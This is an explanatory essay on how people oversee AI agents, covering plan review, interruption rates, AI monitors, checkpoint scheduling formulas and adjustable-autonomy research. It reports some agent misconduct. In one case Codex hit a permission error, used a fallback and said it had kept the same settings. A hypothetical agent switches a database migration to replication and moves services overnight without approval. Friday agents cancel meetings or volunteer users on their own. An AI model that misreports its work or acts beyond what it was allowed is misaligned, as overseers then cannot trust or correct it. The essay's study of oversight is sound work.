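There are several likely reasons. Users usually see a plan soon after writing the request, while they still remember what they wanted. They have few plans to read, and the plans are in plain language. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of existing systems, found that plans and previews of file changes give reviewers the most information. Most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which gives reviewers the least. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, because the agent hasn't built anything yet, and the user may only want it to take a different approach.

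The rejection rate therefore suggests that people read plans and have opinions about them. Anthropic doesn't report whether the rejected plans were worse, so the rate doesn't show that people can tell good plans from bad ones.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people could judge an AI assistant's work when asked to. Its 248 participants used a simulated assistant, built on GPT-3.5-turbo, for six everyday tasks such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. The assistant's initial plan was correct for three tasks and flawed for the other three. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each step as the assistant carried it out, some could do both, and some could do neither. All of them said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

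The 127 participants who had to accept the plan as written trusted flawed plans about as often as correct ones (87 percent of each, averaged over the tasks). One participant who could edit the plans mostly left them alone because "they looked fine".

One example shows why flawed plans looked fine to participants. The user wanted to buy euros and then sell dollars, and the plan put both transactions into one step. The assistant could perform only one action per step, so it missed one. The plan read sensibly, and participants had to know how the assistant would execute it to see the mistake. A tutorial had explained how steps worked.

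Letting people edit the plans didn't solve the problem. Of the 121 participants who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. Some fixed the currency plan, raising that task's success rate from zero to between 10 and 13 percent. But their edits made the three correct plans worse on average. When the assistant carried out the plan without further checks, success at setting an alarm fell from 95 percent with the original plan to 75 percent with edited ones. People who often change plans are not necessarily good at recognizing bad ones, and the same could be true of the users who reject 39 percent of Claude Code's plans.

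Participants did better when the error appeared during execution. In a trip-planning task, the plan was correct, but the assistant tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. With the plan unchanged, reviewing each step raised the success rate from 6 to 23 percent. Overall, He and colleagues found that involvement during execution helped more consistently than involvement in planning. But their tasks had only a few steps, so participants had little time to tire of approving them.

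GPT-3.5-turbo is now several generations old, and the participants were handling invented errands with none of their own money at stake. Current models surely make fewer planning mistakes, but the remaining ones may be no easier to notice, because a plan that won't work can still be fluent and well organized.

### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users supervise differently from new ones. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reported that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users, where a turn is one continuous stretch of work by the agent.

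People may let oversight lapse as they grow comfortable, intervening only once something has visibly gone wrong. Anthropic favors another explanation, that users switch from approving actions to monitoring the work. They have little need to interrupt when they approve every step, but have to watch the agent and step in when they let it run.

Neither the figures nor the reasons for the interruptions show which reading is right. In 32 percent of cases, users stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction, in 17 percent because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 5 percent to change the requirements. Anthropic's list of common reasons doesn't include stopping a dangerous action. These users were evidently paying attention, but mainly to whether the work was going well.

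The turns were also short, with a median of about 45 seconds and a 99.9th percentile of about 45 minutes. Their interruption rate is therefore weak evidence of how people oversee an agent they leave running overnight. People with 750 sessions are also atypical. The data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so reaching 750 sessions by mid-February took about five a day. Anthropic adds that these users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that the default settings steer newcomers toward approving each action.

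The monitoring interpretation seems right for a programmer who watches the agent work and can test its output within minutes, but it is less convincing for long, complex tasks. In a separate sample of tool calls by other companies' agents, a person appeared to be involved in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones, and Anthropic treats both figures as upper bounds.

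Agents also stop themselves. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35 percent of its stops, while 11 percent were to get approval before acting. These questions have an advantage over a stage gate because they arise from the path the agent is taking. In the database job, a question about whether to replace the copying tool with replication would have reached the engineer on Friday night, before any service moved. But the agent has to recognize that the choice matters to her. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and its counts don't show how many important choices Claude made without asking.

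Monitoring is also difficult, as researchers knew long before language models. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a job leaves people to watch the machine and take over when it fails, while depriving them of the practice they need to do so. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied people who made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system. When the system failed, those who understood the situation less well took longer to decide. Their poorer understanding probably came from receiving information passively instead of working with it, and people lost less of that understanding when they kept more control. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues, without measuring the effect, that prolonged use of AI agents degrades the mental abilities that oversight requires.

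### One action without its history

Even an alert reviewer may lack the facts. At the last checkpoint in the database job, the engineer could have read the deletion request carefully and still not learned about the switch to replication or the orders missing from the old database.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the missing history matters. In its main example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Partway through, the agent copies raw invoice rows into a report file, and later it asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the agent may use the email tool, so only the earlier step reveals the problem.

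Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which violated the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces:

| What the reviewer saw | Violating requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The description and the exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
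| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant earlier steps linked to the request | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The benefit of linking the steps is uncertain, since the adjusted estimate was a 7.9-point reduction, with a 95 percent interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Linking also didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps, as reviewers approved 7 of 30 with either version of the log.

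These volunteers had an easier job than most people who supervise agents. Half the requests were violations, and they made only 12 decisions, so they had good reason to stay suspicious and little time to tire. Their logs covered at most 12 steps, while one model's median run on a large game-building task took 1,645 calls. If reading time grew in proportion, a log of that length would take about an hour and a half to read at a single checkpoint. Attaching the full history to each request is therefore impractical for long tasks.

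### Choices that users never see

Someone, or something, has to pick out the few decisions in a long log that deserve the reviewer's attention. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a benchmark called AgentMonBench to test whether AI models can do this. The models act as monitors, which means that they read an agent's work and report choices the user should verify. The benchmark has three parts, each with 100 examples:

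- In SpecGAP, the researchers deleted a few requirements from a software project's specification. The monitor has to find important behavior in the code that the specification no longer covers.
- In SilentSwap, they changed five behaviors in each project so that the code contradicted its specification but still passed its existing tests. One such change replaces exact matching with a looser comparison of meaning, which alters what a score measures.
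- FeedbackTrace uses real coding sessions in which a user objected to something the agent had done. The monitor sees the session up to that objection and has to identify the decision and cite the evidence for it.

SilentSwap challenges the common stage gate "after the tests pass". All 500 changes left the existing tests passing, so a reviewer at that gate would have seen a clean result every time. The eight models used as monitors also had trouble. Given the ordinary project files, they scored between 0.13 and 0.69 out of 1 for explaining what had changed.

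In FeedbackTrace, eight models monitoring sessions from the raw log cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34–55 percent of sessions. Across three of the models, the average fell from 67 percent for the shortest third of sessions to 42 percent for the longest third. When Sun and colleagues reorganized the log into a graph that groups related actions and links them to their evidence, the range for the eight models rose to 37–61 percent.

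All the monitors ran with reasoning off or set to low, so they could probably do better. The benchmark doesn't test people, and it can't be used to estimate how often agents make such choices, because the researchers selected sessions in which a user had objected. FeedbackTrace omits choices that no user noticed.

Sun and colleagues illustrate these choices with five case studies adapted from documented problems in automated research. They ran OpenAI's Codex on each one twice, once with their review tool and once without. In one case, Codex had to compare a new search method with a saved baseline. A permission error blocked its usual way of running the experiment, so it switched to a fallback that also changed how the program generated random numbers for each problem, making the comparison less fair. Without the tool, Codex reported the fallback but said it had used the same settings and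 didn't mention the changed randomization. With the tool, it found the change, corrected it and reran the experiment. The new method still won, but a reviewer reading the first report could not have known whether that result was justified. Each case had only one pair of runs, so the studies can't show how reliably the tool helps.

Monitors can also bring approval fatigue back. In a separate test, Sun and colleagues gave three models 50 sessions that contained a choice worth raising and 50 that did not. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 90 percent of the sessions with such a choice and 88 percent of those without one. GLM-5.3, using the reorganized log, flagged only 16 percent of the sessions without such a choice but missed almost half of those with one.

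## Can the best moments to check be calculated beforehand?

If people can judge only a few requests carefully, those requests should come when a check is most useful. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat this as a scheduling problem. Their method takes the steps of a task, the agent's chance of doing each one correctly, and the time that checks and repairs take, and calculates which checkpoints minimize the user's expected time to get the whole task done correctly.

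### What an error costs

To find out how much work an error causes, Zhou and colleagues watched eight people supervise three existing agents on five tasks, such as booking travel and copying invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. When a result looked wrong, most of them checked it against their request, read through the steps from the beginning until they found the first wrong one, and told the agent how to correct it. Then they waited while the agent redid everything from that step on.

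The model expresses this cycle as a formula. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i* and will next check after step *j*. Each step has its own probability of being correct, given that all the earlier ones were. Multiplying the probabilities for steps *i* + 1 to *j* gives the chance that all of those steps are correct. The chance that step *m* is the first wrong one is the product of the probabilities for steps *i* + 1 to *m* − 1, times the chance that *m* fails when all the earlier steps are correct.

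Let *C* be the time to confirm a result, *D* the time to inspect one step during diagnosis, and *R* the time the agent takes to redo one step. Let *V*(*i*) be the lowest expected time needed to finish from verified step *i*. If the user's next check is at *j*, the expected time is:

T[*i*, *j*] = *C* + P(all correct) × *V*(*j*) + the sum, over each *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*, of P(*m* is the first error) × [(*m* − *i*) × *D* + (*j* − *m* + 1) × *R* + *V*(*m* − 1)]

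Confirmation takes the user time whether or not there is an error. If there is none, only the time from step *j* onward remains. If step *m* was the first error, the user inspects every step up to *m*, waits for the agent to redo steps *m* to *j*, and continues from *m* − 1, the last step known to be correct. The full model also has a term for explaining the correction, but Zhou and colleagues drop it when they solve for the schedule, because the user has to explain each error no matter when it is found.

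*V*(*i*) is the smallest T[*i*, *j*] over all possible next checkpoints *j*. The algorithm finds it by working backwards from the end. Nothing remains after the last step has passed its check, so *V* is zero there. One step earlier, the only option is to check at the end. Two steps earlier, there are two options, and the algorithm has already calculated the later values it needs to compare them.

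### A worked example

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the method with a five-step task. The steps have success probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85, and confirming, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. Once the user has verified step 3, the choice is whether the agent should stop for a check after step 4 or continue to step 5.

The calculation starts from step 4, where only the final check remains. That check costs 1. Step 5 has a 0.15 probability of being wrong. If it is, diagnosing the error costs 1, redoing the step costs 1, and the user is back at step 4, which adds another *V*(4). So *V*(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (2 + *V*(4)), which gives 1.53.

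If the agent runs on from step 3 to step 5, either step could contain the first error:

T[3, 5] = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 2 + *V*(3)) + 0.85 × 0.15 × (2 + 1 + 1.53)

If running on is better, *V*(3) equals T[3, 5], and solving the equation gives 2.39. Stopping after step 4 gives 1 + 0.85 × 1.53 + 0.15 × (2 + 2.39), or 2.96. This is higher than 2.39, so the user should wait until the end.

The following variation is not in the paper, but it uses the same formula. Suppose something changes after step 3, and the last two steps now have only a 0.5 chance of success each. *V*(4) rises to 4. The two options become:

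- stopping after step 4: 1 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (2 + *V*(3)) = 4 + 0.5 × *V*(3);
- running on to step 5: 1 + 0.5 × (3 + *V*(3)) + 0.25 × (3 + 4) = 4.25 + 0.5 × *V*(3).

Stopping now gives a lower loss than running on (8.00 compared with 8.25), so *V*(3) is 8.00. A schedule calculated from the original odds would leave out a check that is worth making under the new odds.

The best schedule is not very sensitive to the chance of success, though. If both steps have the same chance, it has to fall below about 0.62 before stopping becomes the better choice. At a chance of 0.5, keeping to the old schedule and never stopping would take 8.5 units of time on average, only 6 percent more than the minimum. An outdated schedule therefore does little damage as long as time is all there is to lose.

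### Tests with people and with a current model

In the main study, 48 people supervised agents in three kinds of task: filling a shopping cart, editing an image, and playing the cooking game Overcooked. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the calculated checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. The calculated checkpoints reduced the average completion time by 13.54 percent, from about 265 seconds to 229, and 39 participants (81 percent) preferred them. With these checkpoints, people spent more time confirming results but less time diagnosing problems and waiting for the agent to repeat work.

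Zhou and colleagues simulated these agents with fixed speeds and accuracies and put the errors at preset points. This isolated the effect of the schedule, but it also meant that the task suited the scheduler. Every trial in the comparison contained an error, whereas at the accuracies they assumed, about a third of runs would contain none. An extra check in those runs only takes time, so 13.54 percent probably overstates the average saving. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, too short to learn much about approval fatigue.

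The saving also depended heavily on where the error was. Intermediate checks cut completion time by about 29 percent when the error came early and about 2 percent when it came in the middle, but added 4.5 percent when it came late. Real errors may often come early. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to trace the origin of the error in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, and the median origin was 18 percent of the way through the run. This is only modest support for checking early, because a sample of failed runs leaves out errors that agents fixed in time.

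The study compared the calculated schedule only with checking at the end, so it can't show that the calculation beats a simple rule such as "check halfway". In a closer test, reported in an appendix, Zhou and colleagues simulated schedules that placed checkpoints at random, with 5,000 runs for each average frequency. The calculated schedule was only slightly faster than the best of the random ones. Most of the benefit seems to come from having about the right number of checks, and much less from timing each one exactly.

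Advance calculation can be very accurate when the task is uniform. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, had GPT-6 Astra carry out chains of 16 arithmetic steps, all of the same form. A program checked the work every *k* steps, and if it found an error, the model went back to the last accepted checkpoint. With an error rate of ε per step and a check that costs as much as *c* model calls, the expected cost of *n* steps is:

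(*n*/*k*) × (*k* + *c*) × (1 − ε)^(−*k*)

Shorter intervals require more checks but reduce the amount of work that might be thrown away. Zhao and colleagues estimated an error rate of 4.9 percent from earlier runs. Of the intervals they tried, the formula predicted that 4, 8 and 16 steps would require the fewest total calls when each check took 1, 4 and 16 calls, respectively. The measurements matched all three predictions, even though the error rate varied sharply along the chain.

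These conditions are nearly ideal because every step has one right answer, the program that checks each step never makes a mistake, and going back undoes an error completely. The database job from the earlier sections has none of these properties.

### What divergence breaks

The assumption that most obviously fails is that the sequence of steps is known in advance. If the engineer in the database job had calculated a schedule of checks on Friday afternoon, it would have referred to a task that no longer existed once the agent switched to replication, so better estimates of the original odds would not have helped.

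Divergence also changes how likely the remaining steps are to go well. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compared successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task. Successful runs tended to follow a common path of tool calls. Each call off that path raised by 22.7 percentage points the chance that the next call would also be off it. Successful and failed runs did not differ detectably in how closely they followed the path during the first half, so a user who estimated the odds of success from a good first half could be badly wrong about the second. The result suggests that how well an agent does on the expected path is a poor guide to its reliability elsewhere.

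The chance of an error can also change along a fixed path. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a complete plan and all the facts they needed to keep a running sum. Most models did the first step almost perfectly but made more errors as the task went on. When the researchers inserted mistakes into a model's record of its own earlier answers, its later answers got worse. Inserted mistakes had little effect on models that reasoned before answering, so this is probably a smaller problem for current agents.

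Asking the agent to estimate its own chance of success is risky. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents that succeeded on 22 percent of tasks predicted success on 77 percent. If a task had ten equally difficult steps, those figures would mean success rates of about 86 and 97 percent per step. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, a difference of that size changes the number of checks considerably. An estimate from outside the agent may be more accurate. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, trained a simple model on features of whole trajectories, and its confidence estimates were more accurate than those of strong alternatives on eight benchmarks. But a scheduler needs an estimate when much of the trajectory hasn't happened yet.

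Another assumption is that each step is clearly right or wrong. This can fail even on ordinary tasks. One agent in the formative study picked a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport links, and participants couldn't say whether that was an error. For long tasks, *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) predicts whether the whole task will succeed rather than whether each step is correct, because several actions may be valid at any point.

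Divergence makes the problem worse because it removes the plan that a reviewer might have used to judge each step. Moving the search page at 2 a.m. worked, but the engineer had not yet approved the new database for customers, so it is unclear whether the step was correct. The model does not account for steps that the agent carries out correctly but its user would not have authorized.

### Errors that agents fix themselves

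The model also assumes that once an agent has made an error, every later state is wrong until a person intervenes. This assumption fails whether or not the agent has diverged. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 trajectories, and the agents recovered from 725 of them without help. The recovery rate was 54.8 percent in desktop tasks and 32.8 percent in web tasks. Recovery typically took two or three steps, though a few recoveries took dozens. In *GTAGym* (2026), which tests agents in a video game, agents recovered from 179 of 565 first errors within ten decisions.

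A forecast that ignores an agent's ability to recover from errors can badly overstate the risk of failure. Wang, Wen and colleagues calculate an example in which an agent has a 3 percent chance of making an error at each step, and an uncorrected error has a 5 percent chance per step of becoming an irreversible failure. Without recovery, the agent has about a 10 percent chance of getting through 100 steps without such a failure. If it has a 25 percent chance of recovering at each step after an error, this rises to about 60 percent. A scheduler that left out recovery would schedule more checks than the user needs.

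The errors that remain may be the ones that most need a reviewer. In 72 percent of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88 percent of those runs no agent acted on it. They examined only failed runs, so this doesn't contradict the recovery rates, but it does suggest that agents soon notice some kinds of error and carry other kinds to the end.

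*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reaches a similar view. It treats the assumption that errors are independent and occur at a constant rate as a useful but unconfirmed baseline, and describes outcomes as tending toward two extremes, in which runs either go well or derail. A schedule based on average odds fits that pattern poorly because it checks the good runs too often and may check the bad ones too late.

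### Time is not the only cost

The formula's most serious limitation for oversight is that it counts only time, so a mistake matters only for the diagnosis and repeated work it causes. Deleting the only copy of a customer's order counts the same as putting the wrong item in a shopping cart if both take equally long to diagnose and redo.

Suppose that, in the worked example, taking step 5 does additional harm if step 4 is wrong. At the original odds, running on from step 3 saves 0.57 units compared with stopping after step 4, before counting this harm. Running on also has a 15 percent chance of causing the harm, so stopping becomes better once the harm exceeds about 3.8 units, or roughly four checks. If both steps are 99 percent reliable, the threshold rises to about 97 checks. At five minutes per check, that is just over eight hours of work, less than the engineer would lose if she had to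 reconstruct a day and a half of orders.

If the calculation has no term for harm, it schedules fewer checks as agents become more reliable. In the appendix, when every step of a 16-step task is 99 percent reliable, the best schedule has a single check at the end. That may be right for editing an image, but if a step in the middle is irreversible, a check at the end comes too late to prevent a mistake there.

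Redoing a step may not be possible either. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of Wang and colleagues' 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. Restoring the agent's state also doesn't undo effects outside its own system, such as a sent message.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They suggest adding money, risk and emotional burden to the formula, and requiring a check before high-stakes actions however accurate the agent seems. Dong, Hu and colleagues, in *Value of Information*, include the stakes from the start in a rule that weighs the expected benefit of asking a question against the effort it demands from the user. Both approaches require someone to know which action is high-stakes, and in the database job, the high-stakes action changed when the agent diverged.

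The formula also assumes that the fiftieth check is as good as the first. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who gets tired, so that each request makes careless approval of the next one more likely. In this model, sending the reviewer every action is less safe than sending only some. The result comes from a simulation, not a study of people, but it fits the steep fall in refusals that Anthropic observed among its testers. Adding a check can therefore reduce safety as well as take time.

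### Updating the odds and solving again

Zhou and colleagues propose recalculating the schedule during the task. When a user finds an error, the method drops the steps already verified and treats the rest as a new, shorter task. If the agent has changed its plan, the new steps replace the old ones. The same algorithm then calculates new checkpoints. This accounts for the change of plan, provided that the scaffold detects it.

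To update the odds, they suggest a Beta–Bernoulli estimate, a standard way to combine earlier evidence with new observations. Each step has two numbers, α for successes and β for failures, and its estimated chance of success is α/(α + β). The starting values come from benchmark results. Each later success adds one to α, and each failure adds one to β.

The starting values determine how quickly the schedule responds. Suppose a single estimate covers the last two steps of the worked example and starts with α = 17 and β = 3, which gives 0.85. Three failures in a row reduce it to 17/23, or 0.74, but an extra check becomes worthwhile only below 0.62, which would take eight failures. With α = 1.7 and β = 0.3, the estimate also starts at 0.85, but one failure reduces it to 0.57 and changes the schedule. Small starting values make the schedule too sensitive to bad luck, while large ones may keep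 it from changing until the task is over. Zhou and colleagues leave the right balance to future work.

Their appendix simulations indicate how accurate odds would help. In one, a 16-step task had five steps with a 0.9 chance of success each, then four with 0.75, then seven with 0.95. The calculated schedule put more checks among the four weak steps. In another, later results took longer to confirm, and the checks moved farther apart toward the end. When Zhou and colleagues varied the reliability of all the steps together, the schedule checked almost every step at 0.70 or below but only once at 0.99.

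So the algorithm responds sensibly when it has the right odds. But every simulation used odds set in advance, and none ran the live update. The simulations therefore don't show whether estimated odds would reveal the four weak steps before the agent passed them, or how much time recalculating would save after an agent changed its plan.

Live updating also depends on someone noticing which steps succeeded. In the model, nobody knows whether a step was correct until the user inspects it, so a long stretch without checks produces no new evidence about the agent. Users can also miss errors, as participants did in five of the 40 trials in the formative study. If the scaffold records each approval as a success, a tired reviewer who approves everything will raise the estimate, and the method will then schedule fewer checks.

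This problem also affects a wider policy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to relax approval requirements based on an agent's demonstrated performance, rather than fix its level of autonomy. That is sensible if the performance data come from audits or tests, but not if they are only approval rates.

In the database job, updating the odds would have had limited benefit. The copying tool failed three times on Friday night, which would have lowered the odds for copying just as the agent stopped using that method. Replication had no record in this job, so its odds would have come from a benchmark or a guess. A new calculation might still have put a check before the first service moved, especially if the formula included a term for harm. But the engineer was asleep at 2 a.m., and the formula doesn't account for the downside of waiting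 until she answers. Research on adjustable autonomy addresses this problem.

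## What did research on adjustable autonomy learn about handing over decisions?

An agent that has a question for an engineer who is asleep can wait, decide for itself, or find a way to make the delay less harmful. Research on adjustable autonomy, the design of systems in which authority to decide can pass between agent and human during a task, examines when each option is best. Some of the most useful evidence predates language models by two decades and comes from a group of office agents whose developers had to replace the agents' rules for handing over decisions after those rules failed in daily use.

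### Four early answers

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, review four earlier answers to the question of when an agent should hand a decision to a person:

- when the expected utility of handing it over is higher than that of deciding alone;
- when the agent is very uncertain;
- when a wrong decision could do significant harm;
- when the agent lacks the ability to make the decision.

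Roitman's escalation rule combines similar ideas.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) worked out the first answer for LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability *p* that the user wanted this help. If *b* is the benefit of wanted help and *h* is the harm of unwanted help, acting is better than doing nothing when *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *h*, that is, when *p* exceeds *h*/(*b* + *h*). If unwanted help does a third as much harm as wanted help does good, the threshold is 25 percent. LookOut could also ask the user first, and did so when *p* was too low to act without asking but high enough to justify the interruption.

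If the user ignored the question, LookOut displayed an apology and disappeared. The time it waited depended on how likely the user was to want help, so even this early system had no fixed timeout. LookOut therefore had a way to handle late or missing answers, although Scerri and colleagues criticize the approach for lacking one. But it covered only the easy case, where doing nothing is harmless. Many agents have other people or processes waiting for them, and doing nothing can then be the most harmful choice.

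### Electric Elves

Electric Elves was a system of personal assistant agents at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. Each user had an agent, called Friday, that could reschedule the user's meetings, volunteer the user to give a research presentation, order lunch, and track the user's location. The agents ran around the clock, and ten members of a research group used them heavily between June and December 2000.

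The hardest and most frequent decision was whether a user would arrive at a meeting on time. Friday often couldn't predict this. The user usually knew, but asking every time would have been a nuisance, so the researchers had Friday learn when to ask. Whenever a decision came up, it recorded about a dozen facts about the situation and asked what the user wanted and whether Friday should make such decisions alone in future. It used the answers to build two decision trees, or sets of branching if-then rules, one for choosing an action and the other for choosing who should decide.

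The first problem was that Friday waited indefinitely once it had handed a decision to its user. Other people wasted their time at the meeting room because no answer came. The user might have been the better judge, but the rule made no provision for a user who didn't reply. An approval gate with no time limit has the same weakness.

The researchers then added a timeout. If the user didn't answer within five minutes, Friday made the decision itself. This helped, but Scerri and colleagues report four examples of what they call dramatic failures.

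In one incident, Pynadath's agent, Friday, cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. After five minutes without a response, the timeout forced it to choose something, although the wait had not made it any better at deciding. The timeout should have depended on how bad Friday's own choice was likely to be.

Tambe's agent, Friday, cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalized too far from its training examples. Its rule had no separate measure of how much harm a mistake would do, so Friday treated an important meeting like any other that matched the pattern. More examples could in theory have taught it the exception, but the researchers judged that it would need a very large number.

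Friday also volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give, because it had again learned too broad a rule and applied it when the timeout ran out. Users took about two days on average to decide whether to present, so five minutes without a reply was almost no evidence of what Tambe wanted.

Another agent delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was applying its rule correctly, but each delay seemed minor and the rule didn't count the earlier ones. The agent would have needed to look ahead to choose one long delay over four hours of short ones.

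### Planning for silence

Scerri and colleagues concluded that an agent should choose a whole sequence of steps in advance, including what to do if nobody answers. They call this a transfer-of-control strategy. In their notation, H means the human controls the decision, A means the agent does, and a number gives the maximum wait in minutes. Friday's timeout rule, H(5)A, gave the human five minutes to decide before the agent decided instead.

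A strategy can also include an action, written D, that gains time by changing what other people expect. Friday could tell everyone that a meeting would start 15 minutes late, which inconvenienced them less than waiting in a room without news. In the strategy HDHA, the agent asks the user, postpones the meeting if no answer comes, gives the user more time, and decides for itself if there is still no answer.

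To compare strategies, the researchers calculate the expected utility of each one. For a strategy in which the human has until time *T* and the agent then decides, it is:

EU = ∫₀ᵀ *P*(*t*) × [*Q*ₕ(*t*) − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + *N*(*T*) × [*Q*ₐ(*T*) − *W*(*T*)]

The integral covers every moment at which the human might reply. *P*(*t*) is the probability density of a reply at time *t*. *Q*ₕ(*t*) is the expected quality of the human's decision, accounting for the chance and consequences of a mistake. *W*(*t*) is the total loss from waiting until then. The second part covers the case in which no reply arrives, which has probability *N*(*T*). *Q*ₐ(*T*) is the expected quality of the agent's own decision.

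Buying time changes the waiting cost. Suppose the agent takes a D action at time *d*, which costs *k* and moves the deadline back by *m* minutes. If the decision comes later, at time *t*, the total cost is:

*W*(*d*) + [*W*(*t* − *m*) − *W*(*d* − *m*)] + *k*

The first term is the cost already incurred, which the delay can't recover. The bracket is the cost of waiting from *d* to *t*, calculated as if both moments were *m* minutes earlier. When the cost of waiting grows at an increasing rate, this shift to earlier minutes adds less cost, so the delay is worthwhile if the expected saving and the chance of a better decision are together worth more than *k*.

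### How a good timeout becomes a bad one

As an invented example, suppose a person answers at a constant average rate of 0.1 replies a minute, so the average wait is ten minutes. The person's decision has a quality of 10, and the agent's has a quality of 6. Waiting *t* minutes subtracts 0.02*t*² from the value of the decision.

At any moment, waiting one more minute brings a chance of about 0.1 of a decision that is 4 units better, which is worth 0.4. The cost of waiting is meanwhile rising by 0.04*T* a minute. The agent should stop waiting when the two are equal:

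0.1 × (10 − 6) = 0.04*T*, so *T* = 10 minutes

Suppose the task then takes an unfamiliar turn, and the quality of the agent's decision falls to 2. Another minute of waiting is now worth 0.8, and the best timeout is 20 minutes. A timeout fixed at the start would be half that long, so the agent would make the decision itself in 37 percent of cases instead of 14 percent.

The damage depends on how bad the agent's decision has become:

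| Quality of the agent's decision | Best timeout | Expected utility with the best timeout | Expected utility if the timeout stays at 10 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6, as planned | 10 minutes | 7.47 | 7.47 |
| 2, on an unfamiliar task | 20 minutes | 6.54 | 6.00 |
| −20, if a mistake does serious harm | 75 minutes | 6.00 | −2.09 |

The outdated timeout loses only about 8 percent of the achievable value in the second case, but it turns a good result into a harmful one in the third.

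The best timeout also depends on the human reviewer. If fatigue reduces the reviewer's decision quality from 10 to 7 while the agent's stays at 6, the best timeout is only two and a half minutes, because there is less to gain by waiting. If the reviewer goes to bed and the reply rate falls to 0.01 a minute, an agent whose own decision has a quality of −20 should wait seven and a half minutes and then make that harmful decision. This is the correct answer to the equation only because the agent can only wait or decide, and the penalty for waiting grows faster and faster.

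The D action gives the agent a third option, which is to postpone the deadline. In the original example, suppose the agent has waited ten minutes without a reply. Postponing the deadline by ten minutes resets the penalty for waiting to its slow early growth, and is worth up to 1.47 units. If the agent's quality is 2 and it has waited 20 minutes, a 20-minute postponement is worth up to 4.54. In the database job, a pause on Friday night would have caused little disruption at any time before the first service moved, because the old database was still serving customers. The agent could have left everything where it was until the engineer woke up.

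Sometimes an agent should have no timeout. If every minute of waiting does 0.2 units of harm and brings 0.4 units of benefit, the agent should wait however long the answer takes. Scerri and colleagues derive a general version of this result. If the harm from waiting doesn't accelerate and the chance of a reply stays constant, an agent that was right to hand over the decision should never take it back. Waiting indefinitely was a mistake for meetings because the harm from someone's absence grows faster and faster as the minutes pass.

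All these adjustments require someone to notice that a quantity has changed. An agent that still rates its decisions at 6 when they have fallen to 2 will keep the ten-minute timeout. The overconfidence Kaddour and colleagues measured suggests this could happen often.

### Choosing a strategy for each situation

The researchers replaced Friday's learned rules with a Markov decision process (MDP), which models a series of choices where each action leads to new situations with known probabilities and each step has a reward or penalty. A standard algorithm works out the best action in every situation. Friday's model had 2,800 situations for each meeting, each combining facts such as the user's location, the time until the meeting, any reply, and how often Friday had already postponed it.

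A user's location affected the chance of an answer. Users took an average of five minutes to reply at their workstations and an hour on a handheld device, so Friday could switch strategies when a user moved. Under one policy for a certain kind of meeting, it would ask first, wait if no answer came, and later postpone the meeting by 15 minutes on its own.

According to Scerri and colleagues, Friday never repeated its earlier catastrophic mistakes after the change. The remaining errors were typically small, such as asking a few minutes too early. Over the seven months, the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half the meetings were moved or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of those delays itself. The agents therefore had not avoided mistakes simply by asking about everything or by doing nothing, though people still made many of the decisions.

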